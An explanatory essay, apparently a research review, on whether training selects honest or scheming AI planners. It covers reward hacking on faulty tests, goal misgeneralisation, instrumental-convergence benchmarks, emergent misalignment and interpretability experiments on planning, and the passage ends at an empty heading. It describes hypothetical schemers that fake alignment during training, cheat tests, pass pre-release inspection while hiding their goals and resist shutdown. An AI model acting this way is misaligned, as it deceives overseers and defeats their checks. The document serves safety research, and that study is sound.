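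Faulty tests are a more ordinary reason training might penalise the honest planner. Suppose that 2 per cent of the payment agent's tasks contain a test that rejects every correct repair. The honest planner reports the fault and scores 0 on those tasks, while an agent that writes in the expected answer scores 1. The honest planner's average reward is then 0.02 lower. The agent that gains need not be a harmful planner, since an agent whose only goal was reward would cheat in the same way.

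The best reply is that an honest planner doesn't have to lose so much reward. Its goal is to do its assigned task, so it doesn't need to consider whether calculus is good for the world. Mallen and Shlegeris observe that developers today mostly aim for systems that follow instructions, rather than systems that try to work out what would be best for everyone. Developers can also change the instructions to match what they reward, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. If they tell the agent during training that it may write in the expected answers, doing so is no longer dishonest, so the honest planner can do it without losing any reward.

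Reward can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without some of the cheats that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. And when an honest system loses reward for refusing to cheat, training may change its beliefs instead of its aims. The system may come to think that its developers want it to write in the answers. It would then cheat during training but stop once the developers convinced it that they didn't want this, whereas a system that wanted the score would have no reason to stop.

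### The cost of a hidden aim

The harmful planner may lose reward too, through the extra reasoning that its distant goal requires. Even a small cost would matter if it were steady. To see why, give each planner a weight of 1 and, after every step of training, multiply its weight by e^(−loss), where the loss is the reward it has missed. This is *exponential weighting* with a step size of 1. If the harmful planner loses 0.01 per step and the honest planner loses nothing, then after 500 steps

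harmful weight ÷ honest weight = e^(−0.01 × 500) = e^(−5) ≈ 1/148

Odds that began even are now 1 to 148. At the same rate, Carlsmith's imaginary 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals would lose their numerical advantage in about 6,900 steps. With a loss of 0.001 per step, 500 steps would change even odds only to about 1 to 1.65.

The same arithmetic can also favour the harmful planner. If faulty tests set the honest planner back by 0.02 per step and extra reasoning sets the harmful planner back by 0.01, the harmful planner gains a net 0.01 per step, and after 500 steps the odds are 148 to 1 in its favour. These numbers are illustrative, but a tiny difference can decide the outcome if it always favours the same planner.

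Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage it gets from having a simpler goal. He suggests that developers could increase this disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure, making them reason in writing that people can read, and making real chances to escape harder to tell from traps. But he accepts that the disadvantage might be too small to notice among everything else that affects training.

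A harmful planner could avoid much of the reasoning about its long-run goal by relying on habit, just as someone saving for a house doesn't think about the house throughout every shift. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer could use quick habits suited to each situation and still behave like a schemer when a new situation arose. But habit carries a risk for the schemer. If it only ever pursues reward in training, the parts of the network that determine when to stop pursuing reward may degrade, leaving a system whose only goal is reward. That system would no longer be a harmful planner, but it wouldn't be an honest one either.

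Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, raised a more abstract form of the issue. Someone who searches for an algorithm that has made good predictions, and then relies on it, may have found what he calls a *daemon*. This is a planner that predicts well because doing so serves some aim of its own, and it may stop predicting well when conditions change. He asked whether the smallest *circuit* (a fixed arrangement of simple computing operations) that performs a task could contain a daemon.

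One hope is that the smallest circuit that does a task couldn't contain a daemon. A daemon has to decide to do the task and then do it, so removing the part that decides should leave a smaller circuit that works equally well. This is hard to prove because a daemon's workings could be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. One possible solution is to show that every scrambled circuit has an unscrambled counterpart that is no larger, so that the proof need only cover unscrambled circuits.

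Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued that minimal circuits can be deceptive after all. On some tasks, the smallest circuit may be one that learns as it runs, and that learning could produce a deceptive planner. Another proposed counterexample involves a game against an opponent that chooses its moves by simulating an agent. The smallest circuit that wins might have to contain the same agent, and that agent could help the circuit win in training and then betray it in later games.

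These examples show that making a system small doesn't guarantee safety, but they don't show that deception takes little computation on ordinary tasks. In both, the deceptive planner arises because the task needs an inner learner or a simulated agent, and repairing a payment program doesn't obviously need either. A search for small circuits might still usually avoid daemons, and penalising unnecessary computation might help in practice. But training doesn't search for the smallest circuit, so even a proof that the smallest circuits contain no daemons would have settled only part of the question.

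### What the network learns first

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a network already trained on an enormous amount of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many different characters during this pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, how likely each planner is at the start of reinforcement learning depends partly on the characters in the pre-training text. Marks and colleagues recommend adding examples of good AI characters to that text.

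The starting odds matter most when both planners earn the same reward, because training then leaves the odds unchanged. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against the harmful planner but it earns 0.01 more reward per step, exponential weighting makes them even after about 460 steps, and after that the harmful planner is more likely. Mallen and Shlegeris think that pre-training still strongly influences the behaviour of current models, but they expect its influence to decline as developers do more reinforcement learning.

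The starting point may also affect the order in which a system acquires its aims. A model that has read much of the internet already has a rough idea of what it means to follow instructions within ethical limits. When training starts to give the model aims, this idea may be the closest thing in the network to what its trainers reward, and its aims may form around it. The idea will have flaws that sometimes reduce the model's reward, but the smallest change that corrects a mistake is to improve that idea.

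To become deceptive, this model would need a separate and more accurate idea of what its trainers want, alongside its own goal. A small step towards building one brings no immediate reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. And until the model can tell its own goal from its trainers' goal, it has no reason to deceive them. But if a model came to want paperclips before it had an accurate idea of what its trainers wanted, and understood that it was in training, it would gain immediately by pretending to share their goal. It could then learn more and more about what they wanted without ever coming to want it.

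A critic of this argument questioned what the model's rough idea would be about. A model that had learned about raters' biases from its reading might form its aims around high ratings instead of good work. It might also form its aims while its understanding of the task was still crude, and keep those aims after its understanding improved. The hopeful argument therefore requires the model to understand its task quite well before it forms lasting aims, and to let those aims improve as it learns more.

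Training on short tasks may help an agent understand its instructions before it forms long-run aims. An hour-long repair gives it many chances to learn what its instructions mean and little reason to form aims that reach further than the hour. As another precaution, Carlsmith suggests exposing a model to situations designed to bring out bad behaviour before it understands that it is in training, when it has no reason to hide that behaviour.

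A model that starts out honest might not stay that way. Carlsmith thinks that once a model understands training well enough to play along with it, turning it into a schemer might be the easiest way for training to improve the model's score. It is unclear whether training could do this, because it works by small changes, each of which would have to raise the reward.

If a model learned good habits before it understood training, those habits might keep working well enough that training would put little pressure on the model to replace them. The counterargument is that in almost any complicated task, a system could do slightly better by thinking about its score and being less than fully frank, so the pressure would never quite stop. The experimental evidence on this is indirect. Some experiments suggest that a network that has reached good accuracy tends to keep its solution, even if a simpler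 one exists. In others, networks switched to a different solution late in training, mostly when training also penalised large weights.

Carlsmith suggests that a schemer's goal might also drift. Once the schemer plays along in training, it behaves the same way whatever its goal is, so reward doesn't keep the goal from changing. A system that foresaw this would have less reason to play along, because the goal it was protecting might have changed by the time it was free to act.

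### Adding the influences together

Mallen and Shlegeris combine most of these influences in their *behavioral selection model*. It treats a system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the network that affect what it does. The payment agent's habit of saving a copy before it alters anything would be one. According to the model, how likely a pattern is to influence the deployed system depends on how far the behaviour it causes leads training and developers to keep the pattern, and on the pattern's prior likelihood. The prior likelihood covers everything else, including pre-training, simplicity, speed and the number of goals that fit.

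Mallen and Shlegeris compare motives using a diagram of causes and effects. A coding agent's actions affect the tests it passes and the score it gets from a second model. These determine its reward, its reward determines whether it has influence in deployment, and that influence has long-run consequences. Readers can place a motive on the diagram and check whether pursuing it would lead to the agent being selected. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file that records its reward. Wanting this would help it be selected if the best way to raise the number is to pass the tests, but not if it can edit the file without changing the reward itself.

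A harmful planner has to be deployed to achieve its long-run goal, which makes it harder to remove by inspection than a system whose only goal is reward. When developers test a model before release, they can offer a reward for bad behaviour, and a reward-seeking system may reveal itself by taking it. A schemer is less likely to take it because it needs to pass the inspection. Scoring the agent's reasoning instead of its results, as Christiano's company might have done, doesn't help much either. That would reduce the reward for tampering, but on this account a schemer would be just as willing to please people who were judging its reasoning.

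For the two planners, the model can be written with the same exponential weighting as before:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + n × (harmful reward − honest reward) + ln(harmful pass rate ÷ honest pass rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the odds are those of harmful to honest, n is the number of training steps, the rewards are averages per step, and the pass rates are the shares of each kind of planner that pass inspection. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 99 and both planners always pass. Extra reasoning lowers the harmful planner's average reward by 0.01 per step, and faulty tests lower the honest planner's by 0.005. After 500 steps the odds are about 1 to 1,200. If the two reductions are swapped, the odds are about 1 to 8.

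Researchers could measure some of these quantities with present methods. To find out how much reward a model loses by being honest, they could run it on the same tasks twice, telling it once to report faulty tests and once to pass them by any means. They could deliberately give a model a hidden aim and see whether its scores fall, although an aim that developed by itself might have a larger or smaller effect. They could test the effect of pre-training by changing the text and keeping the later training the same, and they could study the order in which a model learns things by examining copies saved during training. Christiano thought that, with enough care, developers could probably find out by experiment whether correction had taught a model to stop tampering or only to avoid the tampering they would catch.

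The formula leaves out some things that might matter. If an agent is penalised early on for a clumsy cheat, it may never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded, and the average rewards would then poorly predict what it becomes. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their model won't be very helpful if training depends heavily on such accidents. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the follow-up post, also lists culture among the omissions. AI systems that share memories and messages after deployment might pass motives to one another, much as people do, and training scores would not predict which motives spread.

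The starting odds are the hardest quantity to measure. There is no agreed way to divide possible goals into countable units, and nobody can yet tell from a network how many of its weights a particular goal requires. Carlsmith's 25 per cent and Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent differ by a factor of 250, and much of that gap comes from disagreement about how to reason before anything has been measured.

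## Whether trained networks hold planning skill apart from goals

If the transfer claim is right, researchers should be able to give a trained planner a new goal without retraining its planning skill. Suppose they find the payment agent's internal representation of its current task and replace it with a representation of moving customer records to another server. In the earlier example, an agent averaged 0.8 with good heuristics and 0.5 without them. If both averages also hold for the new task, a score of 0.8 would mean the edited agent kept all its planning skill, and 0.5 would mean it kept none. A score of 0.74 would mean it kept four-fifths, since (0.74 − 0.5) ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8.

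A high score would support the transfer claim, because it is hard to explain unless the same skill works for both goals. A collapse in skill would be weaker evidence against the claim, since the researchers might have edited the wrong part or damaged something else. The experiments closest to this test use small networks that play games and language models that write short verse.

### Moving the cheese

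*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network of 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, a simple formula based on three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time.

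A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes from a particular input, unlike its weights, which stay fixed after training. About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, each a rough map of the maze. In eleven of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 activations, at a place they chose, the network often went there and ignored the real cheese.

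They also copied the eleven channels from one maze into another. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was in different places.

The control was far from complete. The researchers measured it by calculating the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to each chosen square. In small mazes this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. With a mean of 0.695, the network would follow a ten-step route without a wrong move about once in 38 attempts (0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026), though it might still reach the square after detours. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track its location. The edits worked worst for squares far from the route to the top right-hand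 corner, so they did not fully remove the network's tendency to go there.

It is also unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal or only its information. If someone moves a restaurant's marker on a driver's map, the driver goes to the wrong street but still wants to reach the restaurant. Mini and colleagues recorded how the presence of cheese changed the activations and subtracted that change. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits the idea that the edit changed only the network's information. The experiment shows that the network's navigation skill works for many destinations, but it gives much less evidence about whether the skill would serve a different kind of goal, such as avoiding cheese.

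### Reading and changing a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle impossible to finish. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from reward alone. Unlike PlaNet, the network had no component designed to predict the results of its moves. It was *recurrent*, meaning that it fed its own activations back in and could work on a problem for several rounds before each move.

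The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use the network's activations for one square to predict what will happen there. One kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved if the agent had to stand still for five moves before starting. In copies of the network saved during training, this extra time began to help solve more puzzles at about the stage when the probes could be used to identify the network's plans well.

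To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built puzzles with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route, and to represent a move towards the long route at its start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded in each of the network's three layers.

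| Route and type of edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The results for untrained probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. The researchers also marked only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This is good evidence that training on reward can produce real planning in a network that nobody designed to plan. It is weaker evidence for the transfer claim, because the edits changed the agent's route but not its goal of putting boxes on targets.

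Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network's internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also paced in circles at the start of some puzzles, which gave it more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training encouraged the pacing.

### Which rules belong to the game

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), found that 59 of the Sokoban planner's 96 channels hold the plan. High activation at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels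 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

The network builds a plan from both ends. Suppose a box stands on the first square of a corridor and its target is the fourth. The box needs a push to the right from squares 1, 2 and 3. The network marks square 1 "right" because the box is there and square 3 "right" because it is next to the target. Learned weights then copy the mark from each square to the next, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the marks meet. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two routes compete, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

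Much of this is specific to Sokoban. The copying weights encode where a push in each direction leaves a box, and other weights respond to the appearance of boxes, targets and walls. But the same rules work for many layouts. Although the network trained only on ten-by-ten boards, it solved a forty-by-forty puzzle after the researchers multiplied the copying weights by 1.4.

This agrees with Wentworth's claim that heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal, at least while the goal is to get a box to some target square. The targets move in every new puzzle, and the planner still works. A goal such as blocking a corridor with boxes would be harder for it, because there would be no target tile from which to start the backward half of the search. The part of this network that comes closest to holding its goal is the set of weights that recognise target tiles and start paths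 there. Someone could probably redirect the network to another square by starting a path there, but not to just any goal they could describe in words.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found a small mismatch between its reward and what it learned to value. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the plan channels don't represent route length. The network usually takes short routes because their two ends join up first, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths. The mismatch is harmless here, but it shows that a planner's internal values can differ from its reward and still lead to good scores.

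### Planning a rhyme

The target is easier to change in tests on language models. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line to rhyme. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and its activations at the end of the first line already included a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

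The researchers could also get the model to end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", by inserting a component for that word. This is close to what the transfer claim predicts, because the model used its ability to steer a line towards a chosen word to reach a target that the task would have ruled out. But the evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from one model, and Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't repeat the work because the model is proprietary.

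Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at one point near the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. For example, one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words that rhyme with "night".

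The researchers also checked whether the model had written the rest of the line to suit the new ending. They removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the model complete what was left. It supplied the new rhyme about as often as it supplied the right rhyme for an ordinary line. In a separate task, steering a model towards a different answer to a question also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer.

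### Disagreement about how much the models plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found much less planning. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes that word to appear and shapes the words before it. They studied five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model represented "accountant" before it chose "an". Smaller models often wrote "a", but they chose "an" much more readily when the researchers strengthened their representation of "accountant" fivefold.

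In couplets, by contrast, steering the larger Qwen models changed their rhymes, but the new lines led up to the new rhymes no better than the old lines had. Near the end of the second line, the models seemed to detect that a rhyme was due and use the first line to determine which one. They could rhyme well this way without planning the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, explain how a probe can make a model seem to plan more than it does. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a run in which the first line ended differently. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, up to 63 per cent of the second lines took the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in the other 13 models, because they still relied on the last word of the first line and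 didn't use the rhyme information present at the line break.

This raises a doubt about the more optimistic result. In many of their models, Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme only by editing the last word of the first line. That may be closer to misreporting the word a writer has to rhyme with than to giving the writer a new plan. The restaurant marker on the driver's map raised the same difficulty. Maar and colleagues' check on the rest of the line partly answers the doubt, since the models did adapt their wording. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place in their test, so the two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things.

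They also agree that models plan with different mechanisms in different kinds of task, which matters more for the transfer claim. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues traced most of the effect on four couplets to two *attention heads*, parts of the network that carry information from earlier words to later ones. These heads contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for writing couplets, and called the models' planning abilities "piecemeal". Within each kind of task, a model could swap one rhyme or answer for another. This evidence suggests that planning skill is separable from the particular target within a kind of task, but much less so across kinds.

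These findings concern planning inside the network before it writes the next word, and they may understate the planning that reinforcement learning would produce. During pre-training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it predicts the next word, so its bad planning doesn't affect the text it continues from. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model that learns from its own attempts has to continue from its mistakes, and may therefore face more pressure to plan.

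### Habits or search

Piecemeal abilities are roughly what one would expect from Ivan Vendrov's 2022 argument that gradient descent doesn't select for search inside a network. Listing possible actions and working out the consequences of each takes a lot of computation, and a large set of habits, each suited to one sort of situation, might earn the same reward with less. If so, the network would have no general planner that could serve a new goal, and its skill would decline as goals became less like those in training.

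Wentworth replied that search needn't list whole plans, because it can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem and reuse one procedure on each subproblem. In a comment, Vendrov agreed that a general way to generate heuristics was a strong reason to expect search, and said the argument had substantially changed his mind. But he thought the advantage of reusing a procedure applied only to recurrent networks. Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers without looping back.

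He also still rejected the argument that training favours search because search is compact. On the standard account, he said, training with a penalty on large weights favours solutions with small weights, which needn't be the ones with the shortest description. He added that if a compact solution left most of a network's weights free to vary, researchers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice they managed about a factor of two before performance dropped sharply. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, replied that freedom in half of all directions would already be a lot, and that the free directions might be combinations of many weights, so researchers couldn't simply delete individual weights to remove them. Bushnaq also had some mathematics suggesting that small weights and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent.

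The experiments partly support both sides. The clearest case of learned search is the Sokoban network, which is recurrent, while the transformers showed a patchwork of habits, as Vendrov's point about recursion would suggest. But the Sokoban planner is also made of habits, since its search consists of many simple rules acting together, such as one that copies a mark to the next square. So finding habits in a network doesn't rule out search, and it is more useful to know how wide a range of goals those habits can handle together.

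A transformer can also compensate for its lack of a loop by writing out its reasoning. A coding agent that does this reads each step back before it produces the next, so it can set itself a subproblem, solve it and return to the main task. Vendrov's objection is therefore weaker for such an agent than for the models he had in mind in 2022.

### From small games to systems that follow instructions

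The maze and Sokoban networks show that training on reward can produce internal plans and movable targets, but they don't show how often this happens in larger systems. They were also easier to study than a coding agent would be. A target in a maze has a position, so researchers could look for a spot of high activation on a map, but nobody knows what form "keep control of the company's computers" would take in a network's activations. The whole game was visible on the board, only a few moves were possible, and the kind of goal never changed, whereas a coding agent has incomplete information, an enormous number of possible actions, and a goal that comes from a written instruction.

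A model that repairs a payment program when asked, and plans a database or a holiday when asked, is already retargetable in one sense, because it plans competently for each new goal without any change to its weights. If the agent averaged 0.8 on a wide range of unrelated requests, it would pass a version of the test at the start of this section in which the goal is changed by instruction instead of by editing activations.

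This is better evidence for the transfer claim than the mazes, because it involves tools, permissions and obstacles that a harmful project inside a company would also involve. It shows that the agent's skill isn't tied to the goal of any single task, and it makes misuse easy to imagine.

But an agent's success at following instructions doesn't show that it would still plan well without the aim of following them. It may plan well only when the text in front of it states a goal. A harmful planner has a goal that nobody gave it, so it would have to supply that goal to its own planning machinery. If it wrote the goal into its reasoning as though it were an instruction, it could use its skill at following instructions to pursue it. If it kept the goal unwritten, it would have to rely more on planning inside the network, which was short-range and inconsistent in the models tested so far.

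Good performance on many instructions also does not prove that a network has one general planner. A large enough collection of habits, each triggered by a familiar kind of request, would perform just as well until it met a request unlike anything in training. Requests that combine distant fields, or that need much longer plans than the training tasks, would be a better test than more familiar ones.

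To test more directly whether the agent's planning skill works for a goal missing from its instructions, researchers could leave the written instruction alone and change the goal inside the network. They could record the agent's activations while it plans the transfer of records, insert them while the instruction still tells it to repair the payment program, and score the resulting plan. If the agent produced a muddled plan for both jobs, its planning would seem to depend on the written instruction. If it planned the transfer as well as it does when asked, its planning skill would work for a goal that isn't in the instruction, as a harmful planner's would have to.

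## What training on tasks has done to models' aims

Editing the goal inside a network shows which goals its planning skill could serve, but the selection claim is about the goal that training gave it. To identify that goal, researchers usually test a trained system in a situation where two goals that led to the same behaviour in training would lead to different behaviour. If the system still acts competently, its choice is evidence of what it was aiming at. This doesn't show how far ahead the system aims, since it can learn the wrong goal and still pursue only outcomes within the current episode.

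### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments designed to show this. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agents still got through the level competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

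Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but running to the end and fetching the coin earned the same score on every training level. The honest and harmful planners also earn the same score in training, though the goals in CoinRun were harmless.

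Agents went for the coin far more reliably when its position was random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which scattering coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to seek them out anywhere. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that kept learning in the altered levels also came to pursue the coin, although it received no information about reward there.

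Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had not rewarded colour over shape, so this preference came from inductive bias.

These experiments show that an agent can learn a skill without learning the intended goal, which the selection claim requires. But the goals were short-term. Each level was a separate episode, and nothing suggests that an agent at the right-hand wall had any further goal. Moving the coin also worked because the researchers knew which two goals to separate. The equivalent for a harmful planner would be a real chance to take control. Developers can't safely include one in 2 per cent of their training tasks, and a planner might recognise an imitation.

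### Keys that became ends in themselves

Another game is closer to the worry about instrumental subgoals. The agent needed keys to open chests, and it earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then gave it twice as many keys as chests. The agent treated the keys as an end in themselves, routinely gathering all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless and fetching them caused delay.

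A payment agent might similarly come to want access to records for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a simple mathematical model to show how much damage a confusion of this kind can do when it gets into the reward. Suppose an agent waits 98 steps, on average, for an opportunity. It then spends one step on a means, at a cost of 1, and one step at the goal, which is worth 200. Over the 100 steps it averages

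(200 − 1) ÷ 100 = 1.99 per step

Now suppose the trainers mistakenly give 10 points for each step spent at the means, one-twentieth of what the goal is worth. An agent that keeps completing the cycle scores (200 + 10) ÷ 100 = 2.1 per step. An agent that stays at the means forever scores 10 per step, so training favours staying there. By the trainers' real standard, staying there scores −1 per step, the worst possible result.

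People can easily produce such a reward, because they tend to approve of a step when they expect it to lead to something good. A reviewer may give the payment agent a high rating for getting permission to read the logs, and a method that learns rewards from such ratings can mistake the permission for the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that one standard method makes this mistake under certain conditions.

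They trained no models, and their example depends on the agent being able to stay at the means indefinitely. An hour-long repair ends before the agent can benefit for long from hoarding access, so the argument applies more strongly to agents that run for weeks. As far as anyone can tell, the key-collecting agent had no aim involving keys beyond the end of the level.

### Instrumental subgoals during reinforcement learning

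*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in which a model could avoid shutdown, break into computers, copy itself, hide unwanted behaviour, pretend to be aligned or deceive someone. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a case of it.

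In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to test 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved over the course of its training. Its developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to produce the preferred answer of a pair, and finally, through reinforcement learning, to solve problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. The last stage resembles the payment repair.

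| Version | Cases out of 76 | Share (%) | 95% confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| End of reinforcement learning | 9 | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

Between the end of imitation and the end of reinforcement learning, the model stopped showing the behaviour on 13 tasks and began showing it on three. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion weights, the rate of the behaviour fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

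Alparslan and colleagues did not find the highest rate of instrumental behaviour at the end of training. This is evidence against the simplest form of the selection claim, in which more training on checkable tasks always produces more of this behaviour. They suggest that getting a sum or a program right gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or resist shutdown.

This is fairly weak evidence because the measure is rough. Two judge models agreed on 69 per cent of the labels on average. They agreed on only 55 per cent at step 200 and 88 per cent at the end, so the peak at step 200 is less certain than the low final figure. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If later versions of the model reasoned for longer before answering, the judges may have seen less of what those versions decided to do.

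The tasks also give the model much of its motive. In one, the model reads that its boss will be angry about a delay and may replace it, and then has to write a progress report. A misleading report would show that the model is willing to deceive in that story, but not that it carries a goal from one task to another. A lower score doesn't prove that the tendency has gone either, because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, the model may only have become less likely to express such reasoning. The benchmark therefore doesn't establish that the model has a long-run or a short-run goal.

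### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a small amount of training on one kind of task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. They *fine-tuned* language models (trained finished models further) on examples of insecure code that didn't mention the flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen models.

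The evidence that the model wants to enslave humanity, which would be a long-run goal, is its answer to a question, and a model can give such an answer without planning to act on it. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues offers a natural explanation. Someone who hands over unsafe code without saying so is probably an unpleasant character, and unpleasant characters say unpleasant things about other subjects. Other researchers have found features in models' activations that correspond to misaligned characters and control the effect.

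Betley and colleagues' finding undermines the assumption that training on short tasks can affect only how a model behaves on those tasks. It doesn't show that success at ordinary short tasks makes a model malicious, because their models learned by imitating examples and none earned reward for succeeding at anything.

Critics have since questioned how much of the effect comes from malicious data. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes fine-tuning models on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, then asking them eight questions from Betley and colleagues' study, 150 times each. A judge model scored the answers for coherence and alignment. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned after training on the aesthetic data, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) after training on the scatological data. Other researchers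 had found 4.0 per cent after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. At rates this low, the test can't distinguish a model that has learned malice from one that further training has made less stable.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the phenomenon as much more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers equalised the lengths, models could switch repeatedly between bad and good behaviour. Because the change reverses so easily, it looks more like a shift in manner than a settled aim.

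A single misalignment rate can make a model look more or less misaligned than it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and that evaluators may mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour. Two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways, and a low rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) proposes that some apparent misalignment may come from models producing the bad behaviour that researchers seem to be looking for.

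### The same cheat with and without permission

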